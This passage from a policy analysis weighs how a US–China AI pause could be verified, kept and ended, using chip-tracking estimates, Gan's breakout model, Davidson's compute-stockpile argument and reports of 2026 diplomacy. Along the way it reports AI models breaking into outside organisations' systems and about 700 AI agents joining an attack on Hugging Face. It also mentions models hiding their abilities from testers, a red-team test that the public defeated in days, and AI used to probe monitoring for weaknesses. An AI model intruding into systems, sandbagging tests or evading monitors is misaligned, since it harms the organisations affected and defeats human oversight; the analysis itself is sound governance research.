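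### People who know

Staff can reveal things that instruments can miss, such as a second laboratory or an order to falsify records. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could protect and reward whistleblowers, without any new technology.

The chance that someone talks depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 500 people work on a covert project, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will report it. With 50 people, the chance falls to 22 per cent. It also falls to 22 per cent with 500 people if the government selects and frightens them well enough to cut each person's chance to 0.05 per cent.

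Interviewers also do not know how well a selected employee can lie. Plan A favours better lie detectors, but governments could use them to find dissidents. As AI takes over more research, covert projects may need fewer people, which would make interviews and whistleblower programmes less useful.

### The estimates behind Plan A

The figure of 98.5 per cent for traceable chips comes from the AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects, according to Astral Codex Ten. In its summary of the interview with Kokotajlo, 80,000 Hours says that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. It also says that the initial monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. These costs roughly agree with Cankaya's estimates for taps.

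Astral Codex Ten also reports the group's calculation that a country using the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But the group writes in *Additional research for Plan A* that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it still has "substantial uncertainty" about them.

Epoch AI's median estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The table shows how quickly China could complete a training run using only undeclared chips, for different shares of that total. It covers a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations and one a thousand times larger, and assumes that all the undeclared chips work together at full rated speed.

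| Share undeclared | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 6 days | 16 years |
| 1.5% | 30,000 | 9 hours | 13 months |
| 33%, equal to all the smuggled chips | 660,000 | 25 minutes | 18 days |

Real training runs usually achieve less than half the rated speed, so the times would be at least twice as long. Even so, 1.5 per cent of China's chips could break the draft treaty's limit within a day. Inspectors therefore cannot prevent every forbidden run, but they can keep the stock of hidden chips small enough that a very large run would take years.

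Plan A's estimate of a decade is much longer than the table's 13 months because a covert project would need many experiments as well as one large run. Better methods would shorten both times. If the computation needed kept falling by two-thirds each year, a run that takes 13 months now would take about six weeks in two years.

The hidden share is the least certain part of the calculation. Investigators may find 98.5 per cent of chips if nearly all of them are in large data centres. However, if China could conceal even a tenth of the smuggled chips, it would have 66,000 hidden chips, or 3.3 per cent of its total.

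### Inspectors now or new technology first

In August 2026, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argued that the United States and China could check a slowdown without any of this new equipment. Inspectors from each country would work inside the other's leading AI companies. They could question staff, examine the hardware, and read internal messages, code and records of what the chips were doing. AI agents could help them search the records. Governments would use chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data to look for hidden projects.

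In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues also think states will be able to evade the technical layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress.

The two positions are closer than they look, because much of the disagreement is about how much each country can safely reveal, which is the transparency–security trade-off. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work and that inspectors must not learn their secrets. AI Frontiers accepts that inspectors will learn companies' secrets. Scher and Thiergart write that greater access, such as physical inspections, can often replace technology that does not exist yet.

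AI Frontiers argues that companies would lose little from inspections, because employees change jobs and rival states can already steal much of what they know. This is plausible for training methods, but stealing a secret takes effort and may fail, while an inspector with access to the company's messages could read it. An inspector might also learn how to attack the company's systems. The article compares its proposal to American and Russian inspectors counting warheads. Those inspectors counted covered objects so that they would not see the designs, whereas inspectors who read an AI company's code would see the design.

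Human inspectors would also have to check many records and judge whether research was permitted. Current experience suggests that companies would need to become much more open. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recently had to send companies prepared questions and let them redact the answers, according to Planned Obsolescence, whose author works there. For months, only a few METR employees could see and discuss all the information. If companies were fully open about their research, outsiders could look for problems they had not known to ask about.

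Crude methods are best suited to a complete halt in which the largest data centres are switched off, because inspectors would need only to count chips, read power meters and look for hidden sites. They are less suited to Plan A's supervised advance, in which companies keep training and inspectors must work out whether each model is below the ceiling. Governments could start with crude methods and add equipment as it becomes ready, but until then they would have to accept either more spying or less useful computers.

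### Evidence that officials explain away

Even good inspections may produce unclear evidence. If a data centre cannot account for 1 per cent of its chips' time, the cause may be broken chips, poor records or the training of a forbidden model. Officials must decide which explanation to believe, and they may prefer the one that lets them keep the agreement or avoid a confrontation.

An important objection to Plan A, which otherwise does not depend on good faith, is that it still relies on officials to judge the evidence fairly. Plan A describes failures in which the monitoring works but regulators defer too much to companies, or leaders underestimate risks because they want a project to succeed. More sensors would not prevent this, because the same officials would interpret the additional evidence.

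Officials can also make the opposite mistake, as the Americans did when they took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as proof that it had weapons. An agreement could make both mistakes less likely by stating in advance what would happen after a particular finding. For example, if more than 1 per cent of a data centre's chip time was unexplained, inspectors would visit within a day, and the owner would switch off the chips concerned until the inspection was over. The inspectors could also send the same evidence to both governments at once, as the Americans did in Sinai, so that neither could ignore it without the other knowing. But each government would still decide whether to enforce the rule, and would be most tempted to make an exception when enforcing it would cause a crisis.

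## How long an AI pause stays safe and how it ends

Evidence of cheating is useful only if the honest side still has time to act on it. During an AI pause, that time can shrink even while both countries comply, because factories keep making chips. A secret project that would need a year to overtake its rival if it began at the start of the pause might need less than six months if it began two years later.

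### Why the response window shrinks

The economist Gan (2026) calculated these times in *Agreements Have a Clock*, using a model of two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The follower then secretly resumes development while the leader waits.

The follower can do its own research and learn from the leader's discoveries. Learning from the leader provides about four-fifths of the follower's progress at first, but it slows as there is less left to copy. A follower six months behind therefore takes twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped.

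Round numbers show how this works. Suppose the follower is 30 units of capability behind and gains 5 units a month, 4 by learning and 1 from its own research. At that speed it would cover the distance in six months. But halfway there it learns only 2 units a month, and near the end almost none. If its own research adds a units a month, it catches up after

(30/4) × ln(1 + 4/a)

months, where ln is the natural logarithm. When a is 1, this comes to about 12.

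The value of a grows during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so the follower could do research twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. Setting a to 2 and then to 4 gives catch-up times of 8.2 and 5.2 months. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up as AI improves, gives 8.61 and 5.74 months. The follower is still as far behind as it was on the first day, so comparing the two countries' best models would not reveal that it could now catch up faster.

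### When monitoring costs too much

Gan also asks how long both countries would find the agreement worth keeping. In the example, survival is worth 1 to a country and strategic control is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one breaks out and the other does not respond. A country's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe times the combined value of survival and its share of control, minus its costs.

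| Who develops AI | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This country alone | 0.8 | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Neither | 0.9 | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both | 0.6 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| The rival alone | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the honest side discovers a breakout in time, it resumes development too, and both countries get the 1.0 from racing. If the chance of timely discovery is q, cheating is worth 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q), or 3.2 − 2.2q. This is no better than the 2.5 from restraint once q reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. Such a low chance is enough because, compared with restraint, a cheat gains 0.7 if undiscovered and loses 1.5 if discovered in time.

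The honest side has to discover a breakout before the follower catches up. Let m be the average number of discoveries a month that inspectors would make if a breakout were under way. Their chance of at least one discovery in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 per cent when mw is about 0.383. A shorter window therefore requires more intensive monitoring for the same chance of discovery.

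In Gan's model, monitoring at level m lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Deterrence requires an m of at least 0.383/w, where w is the window in months. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for it |
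|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but they would cost more than either country gains from the agreement, so both would do better by racing.

### What moves the end date

The example assumes a planned pause of 36 months and a leader that can restart immediately. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results.

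| Change | Last month in which the agreement is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worthwhile |

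Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, it removes about a third of the remaining risk of catastrophe. Applying the same cut to the 10 per cent risk in the example raises the payoff from cooperation to 2.6. Cheating then becomes less tempting, and both countries can accept more monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

A follower with as much compute as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months through its own research, even if it starts six months behind. Halving the price of monitoring would make an agreement with such a follower possible, because a window of 3.45 months would then be enough. But by Gan's formula, the window would fall below that after about five months.

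If the two countries' AI is equally capable, a country that cheats is ahead from the first day, so whether the agreement works depends on how long a lead the cheat needs to win. At the original price of monitoring, an agreement never works if a six-month lead is decisive. If the cheat needs twelve months, the agreement works until month 12.4. Plan A would help China catch up before a pause of about five years, so it would need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, or some other way to stop a breakout.

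### How far to trust these numbers

Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring to illustrate the mechanism, so these dates are not forecasts, and small changes to those values affect the results a great deal. Gan also tried risks based on the AI Futures Project's estimates, which put the chance of catastrophe in a race at 80 per cent. At that level of risk, a leader that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, so it could not credibly threaten to restart. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to be credible, and the agreement is worthwhile only from then until month 10.4.

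That result complicates the argument that a race to superintelligence is "lose-lose". A government that believes this argument has no reason to cheat, but it also has little reason to respond when its rival cheats.

The 32 per cent figure still means that 68 per cent of breakouts would succeed if deterrence failed. A government willing to accept only a 10 per cent chance of a breakout succeeding would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which is more than three times the amount either country would pay for in the example.

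Gan also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat. But in the model's simulation, a leader that waits the full three years while the follower cheats still reaches the final milestone first, because its research is much faster once it restarts. The model therefore fits a world in which a temporary lead is enough to do lasting harm, perhaps through a military attack.

Gan's model counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets it could reveal. If inspectors learn things that would help an attacker, as Coe and Vaynman fear, the agreement may stop being worthwhile much earlier. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Even when monitoring takes few enough resources to sustain an agreement, racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that a country that expects its rival to cheat does best by cheating too. Gan therefore shows when an agreement could hold, but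 not that two suspicious governments would choose it.

### A faster race after a collapse

Tom Davidson worries about the same accumulation of chips, but on a much larger scale. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry wood. The fire stands for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves them and progress becomes extremely fast.

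Under Plan A, the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

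Methods would accumulate too. Companies would publish their research, and governments would decide which discoveries were too dangerous to use. A cheat could then start using all the forbidden ones at once. More countries and companies would have enough chips and knowledge to cheat, and each would worry that another might win within a week. That would tempt each to move first. Rivals that had partly stood down their nuclear forces might be tempted in much the same way to restore theirs first.

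How much harm a pause does if it collapses into a faster race depends on how dangerous the original race would have been. Davidson points out that if that race was 99 per cent likely to cause extinction, making it a hundred times faster can hardly make it worse. But if the risk was only 10 per cent, because a shortage of chips would have prevented an intelligence explosion, a pause that ended the shortage and then collapsed could do great harm.

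In Gan's simulation, a two-year joint pause followed by development at full speed lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent, even though each side restarts with 16 times as much compute. The improvement comes from safety research done during the pause. However, Gan counts the danger from each advance in capability but not the danger of advances coming too quickly for people to react. Gan also assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI. If the other country's programme instead continues to the end, the chance of catastrophe is 99 per cent without the pause and 79 per cent with it.

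### Destroying the stockpile

Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country could use kill switches or bombs to destroy the other's new data centres in third countries. Davidson sees three difficulties with this proposal.

The rival has to notice a breakout quickly. If detection takes several days, the intelligence explosion may already be over, or the cheat may have copied its models and methods to a safe place before losing its data centres. A cheat could also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to help with this search, but inspectors need to study the same weaknesses to fix them.

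The rival also has to destroy the computers before the cheat can protect them. A cheat might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism and fly in troops to guard its data centres. Keeping the cheat's armed forces out of the host country and the surrounding area would help. A third power makes the arrangement harder to enforce. If Europe had advanced AI and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them, and China and Europe could cheat together.

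Davidson is most worried that the honest side would decide not to act. Under nuclear deterrence, neither side attacks because each knows the other would strike back. If one side cheats on a pause, the honest side has to destroy the cheat's data centres, knowing that it will lose its own in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the cheat from rebuilding, and by then these might make up most of both economies. A president who doubted that superintelligence was dangerous would find it very hard to order this.

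China would have another reason to hesitate. Davidson expects it to have more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040. But both countries would keep some chips in reserve, in proportion to what they owned before the deal. After mutual destruction, only these reserves would be left, so China would have a tenth as much compute as the United States.

Davidson's possible solution is to program highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without a human decision. This would make the threat more believable but a false alarm much more dangerous, because nobody would have the authority to wait, as Russian officers did during the Norwegian rocket scare of 1995.

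### Capping chip production

The alternative is to make fewer chips. In Gan's model the window shrinks only because compute grows, so freezing both countries' stocks would stop it from shrinking. Slower growth would also help. Davidson's figures for the second half of the 2030s imply that compute will grow by roughly 60 per cent a year. At that rate, the formula above gives a catch-up time of about six months at the end of a five-year pause. If compute doubled every six months, the catch-up time would be less than one month.

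A cap on chip production would be easier to check than many rules about AI, because few factories can make advanced chips. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues provides for tracking each new chip, but it does not limit how many the factories make. The factories' owners would lose a lot of money under a cap, and Davidson notes that Nvidia has successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips.

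A cap on chips would still let AI methods improve. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, better methods make a fixed stock of chips three times as useful every year. Compute that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year, so a cap would remove the larger cause of the shrinking window for a safe pause. Governments would still have to restrict research or detect projects that used its results.

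Davidson would ban new AI data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better methods, which reverses Plan A's approach. He sees two main drawbacks. First, with few chips, developers may have to use smaller models that reason in strings of numbers nobody can follow, instead of large models that reason in readable text. Second, better methods are easier to steal than chips, so secret projects would benefit from them. Developers could reduce this second problem by choosing methods that work only on very large systems, or by designing software that runs badly on any chips but their own.

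He is unsure which approach is safer but would start with the cap because it is easier to reverse. Governments can build more chips later if they need them, though it will take time, but to get rid of excess chips they would have to persuade the owners to destroy them.

### Dates, conditions and votes

Most proposals for a pause give more detail on how it would work than on how it would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at arms control and environmental treaties and found none that defined success and ended once the parties achieved it. Instead, the treaties mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

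Finke considers an agreement that limits the computation used in training and raises the limit in steps once the parties meet some condition. Finke grades possible conditions by whether they track the real danger, whether everyone can tell that the parties have met them, how much freedom they leave to governments, and how well similar terms have worked before.

| Condition | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves governments free | Precedent |
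|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No recent AI accidents or misuse | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Ending a pause on a fixed date is simple, but AI may be no safer by then. Companies that expect the pause to end on time can also spend its last months preparing to resume development at full speed. But a fixed date has one advantage in Gan's model. In the last four months of a three-year pause, a follower no longer has time to catch up before the pause ends and the leader restarts. By the same reasoning, a pause of less than a year would protect the leader without inspectors. This favours short pauses with a thorough inspection before each renewal, although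 the follower would still need protection against a breakout by the leader.

Safety conditions fit the purpose better but are difficult to write. Finke describes one company-style test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A council of experts could judge the evidence instead, but governments might disagree with it about which risks matter. Companies would also press it to approve a restart, while a country that was behind might want to delay one. A condition based on the number of accidents is even easier to manipulate, since anyone who wanted the pause to continue could cause some.

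If governments have to decide jointly whether to end a pause, the result may depend on what happens when they cannot agree. Under the draft treaty the pause continues, which favours the more cautious government. If the pause lapses instead, the less cautious government can end it by refusing every proposal.

Finke recommends a compromise in which the pause would last five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and they would need governments' approval. If governments could not agree, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. Five years would give researchers time to learn what safety requires, but it is much longer than most of the periods in Gan's examples.

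A country could also leave with four months' notice after an extraordinary event. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly buys enough chips to compete. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could let the outsider get ahead. Governments can abuse such clauses because each decides for itself what counts as extraordinary. North Korea used one to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

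A pause can also collapse. Astral Codex Ten calls this the biggest risk of going too slowly and suggests finishing the work of a deal within a decade or two. A collapse would probably happen during a crisis, when the two governments trusted each other least. They would have more chips than before the pause and no agreed limits on using them. Inspectors might already have left, in which case neither government would know whether the other was ahead, or by how much.

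### Restarting together

The two governments could avoid such a race by restarting in matched steps, as they stopped, like those of Plan A's shared ceiling. After a complete halt, they would first need to recount their chips, including those made during the pause. Under Gan's assumptions, each country would have 64 times as much compute after three years. They could bring it back into use in batches.

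Restarting at the old limit might no longer be safe. If methods had kept improving during the pause at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a training run after three years would achieve as much as one 27 times larger did before. The first models trained after the pause should therefore be smaller than the last ones trained before it, until tests show what the new methods can do.

The time chips take to train larger models would not slow the restart much. A data centre with the computing power of 100,000 H100s could complete a training run ten times larger than the draft treaty's main limit in little more than a day. If the governments raised the limit every month, they might do so several times before anyone had properly tested the first models. Each increase would have to wait until both countries had tested the models trained under the previous limit and inspectors had confirmed that neither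 country had exceeded it.

Both governments would also need to agree beforehand on what would stop the restart, such as a model that hides its abilities from testers. They could then switch off the latest batch of chips, but this might not undo a mistaken restart, because nobody could prove that every copy of the model was gone.

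## Whether the United States and China would agree

By the end of November 2026, leading American AI companies had said they would support a coordinated slowdown, and the American and Chinese governments had begun to discuss the risks of AI. But the two governments had announced no limit on AI development and no way for either to inspect the other.

### What the companies have offered

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about automating AI research. They feared that AI systems would increasingly build their own successors, and that capabilities would then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S.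 and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist also favoured coordinating to slow down if necessary.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate its pace, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which a company can take alone without falling far behind, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

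These offers are conditional, so a company that makes one gives up nothing until someone gets its rivals to agree. The companies' behaviour after the hacking incidents of July is better evidence of their willingness to stop. Both disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems, and both paused training on new models. They largely restarted once they had strengthened their own safeguards, and by early September neither had begun a formal pause of the kind they were recommending. They were willing to lose some time to fix a known fault, but stopping for years while others continue would be a much larger sacrifice.

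The word "pace" is also vague. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggests that governments first set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. If companies crossed one, the government would encourage them to move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. IFP says that AI might still improve much faster under this system than it does today. An executive could therefore support pacing while opposing both the draft treaty and Plan A.

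### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. On 8 September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, rejected a pause. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is an argument against pausing alone, and he did not say whether the United States would pause if it could verify that China had paused too.

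When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet again by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI.

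Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

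On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

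Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. At the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

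The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said no major military operation should begin without a person taking part, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Like the 1994 mutual promise not to aim missiles at a rival, the understanding could not be checked from outside, because a rival could not see whether a person or a program had made a decision.

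Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that he had told Fox News both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". At the press conference where he announced the guardrails, he also said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he keeps to this, the United States could not follow Plan A's proposal to put its data centres in third countries near China.

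The two presidents planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Trade may take up much of their attention. The two countries' trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026) describes reports that Washington was planning new tariffs on China and other countries.

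An article in War on the Rocks (2026) notes that the September arrangements included no verification or enforcement and would not restrain AI development. The November announcements did not add verification, enforcement or restraints on development.

### Beijing's conditions

Beijing's view of slowing AI development is harder to establish. In a speech at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control and expressed some openness to international cooperation. Those remarks could mean anything from testing models more carefully to stopping their development.

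The Chinese state broadcaster, CCTV, was more specific in a post published before the September talks. Many observers took the post as a statement of China's conditions. The two countries would first have to distinguish real security threats from technological competition. The United States would also have to prove that any rules applied equally to its own companies. CCTV suggested that the United States should investigate those companies and make them submit to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models.

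Neither condition rules out a joint slowdown. The first reflects a suspicion that Americans will use safety as an excuse to hold China back, and the chip restrictions in November probably strengthened that suspicion. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has already met most of the second condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, the Trump administration has restricted the release of some American models, and an Illinois law will require independent audits. A Chinese official could reasonably disagree, because the administration has kept its framework for releasing models secret and the audits do not begin until 2028.

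Chinese scholars have written more openly about the obstacles. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who was not speaking for the government, writes that verification problems and a lack of trust complicate talks on nuclear weapons and AI. He recommends expanding cooperation in less sensitive areas, such as assessing the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

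### A pause and its rivals

A verified joint pause would give researchers in both countries more time to make AI safe, without either country falling behind by pausing alone. The Center for American Progress argues that the two governments don't need to trust each other to discuss slowing down, as long as both understand the danger. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. The Center suspects that Beijing worries most about an American company rushing out a model that the company cannot control. If so, inspectors inside American companies would give China some protection it could not get by improving its own AI.

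A War on the Rocks article argues that arms control for AI is unlikely in current conditions. The great powers show little interest in new agreements, as the expiry of New START suggests. AI's many civilian uses make cheating hard to detect, and governments are reluctant to limit AI when they do not know how much military advantage it will bring. The article instead favours confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to share information and reduce misunderstandings. The United States used its hotline to Moscow, set up in 1963, to prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and in 1972 it agreed with the Soviet Union on measures to reduce the risk of crises at sea.

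Such measures can work between governments that both intend to keep racing. Xiao Qian, another Tsinghua researcher, points out that it may become harder to tell whether an AI has malfunctioned or someone has used it to attack. Nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Chinese officials might have suspected the American government, and a quick call could have helped prevent retaliation. But governments can easily abandon confidence-building measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under a European agreement. An incident channel also doesn't slow the development of the models that cause the incidents.

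In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends that each country make its AI safer in its own interest, whatever the other does. The two would share some of what they learned about dangerous capabilities and how to test for them. He thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer but only 2 per cent more capable. He also considers meetings useful, even if officials cannot take each other's promises at face value, because they would help each side judge whether the other had thought seriously about a risk.

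MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, support a similar exchange but warn that sending the wrong delegations could spoil it. When the two countries discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the talks turned into disputes over politics and trade.

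This approach works best for precautions worth taking even if a country's rival ignores them, such as better tests for dangerous capabilities. It does little to secure precautions that would make a country give up its lead, which are the reason for wanting a joint pause. Sheehan accepts that parallel work may not be enough, but thinks it could prepare the way for something stronger.

American officials would rather stay ahead. Bessent argues that the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese models is for American companies to have better ones. A lead also gives a country time to be careful, since it can delay a dangerous model without being overtaken. IFP recommends tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to gain this time and strengthen the American position in talks. It also recommends that the two governments use their dialogue to develop guidelines for managing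 rapid progress and prepare ways to verify them. Trying to stay ahead therefore need not rule out an agreement.

A lead over China is useful only if the leader spends the extra time on safety. A company that is a year ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of an American competitor, and Trump said in November that "whoever wins SI wins". The lead may also be less secure than its supporters hope. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If he is wrong, export restrictions may gain the United States little time while making Beijing less willing to negotiate.

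The threat of sabotage could restrain an AI race without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing data centres. Knowing this, the rival should hold back. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and believe it already exists between the leading AI powers. Its main attraction is that it relies on each government's fear of being dominated, which is easier to count on than good faith.

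To make this threat of sabotage work, a government needs to know when its rival is getting close, and it may have to decide whether to act on weak evidence. The rival has a reason to hide and scatter its computers, which would also make a later agreement harder to verify. Accidents would become more dangerous, because an escaped AI agent that broke into a Chinese data centre could be mistaken for the first stage of American sabotage. The two governments would therefore need the incident channel even more if they relied on sabotage. Sabotage would also not prevent a disaster if each side wrongly believed that its own AI was safe.

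### Who gains from a freeze

Two governments that wanted to stop and could check each other perfectly would still have to agree on terms. A freeze preserves the leader's advantage, while sharing research gives much of it away. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks this complicates any talks on AI cooperation.

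Suppose the United States and China are competing for 100 units of future power. Both believe the race has a 30 per cent chance of ending in a disaster that leaves nothing for anyone. If there is no disaster, American leaders think they have an 80 per cent chance of winning all 100 units, and Chinese leaders put their own chance at 50 per cent. They cannot both be right. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 80, or 56 units, to the United States and 0.7 × 50, or 35 units, to China. Neither will accept an agreement that gives it less.

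| Terms | United States | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop where they are | 70 | 30 | China refuses |
| Both stop and share all their research | 50 | 50 | The United States refuses |
| Both stop and China receives some compensation | 60 | 40 | Both accept |

Better inspection would assure China that it would get its 30 units, but China would still want at least 35.

Whether the two countries would agree depends heavily on how bad their leaders think a disaster would be. If they rate it at −100, far worse than losing the race, racing is worth only 26 to the United States and 5 to China, and both would accept any of the three agreements. But if American leaders saw no risk of disaster, they would demand 80 units and refuse all three, however frightened China was. A government might therefore get better terms by appearing unworried, which is one reason not to rely on either side's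 public statements to judge what it would accept.

Agreement would also depend on the type of freeze. The draft treaty would keep the country with the best existing models ahead, while a common ceiling like Plan A's would let the other country catch up. Each side could describe the version it preferred as equal treatment.

Compensation has helped make unequal terms acceptable before. In 1922, limits on Pacific bases made a smaller fleet acceptable to Japan. The most obvious compensation for China would be access to better chips, but more compute would also help it break out of a pause, as in Gan's model. Sheehan says the United States should refuse to loosen chip controls in return for Chinese action on safety, because a government that acts on safety only as a concession will not do the work properly. MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep chips out of the talks. Excluding chips makes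 sense for an exchange of testing methods, but it would leave American negotiators with less to offer in return for a freeze.

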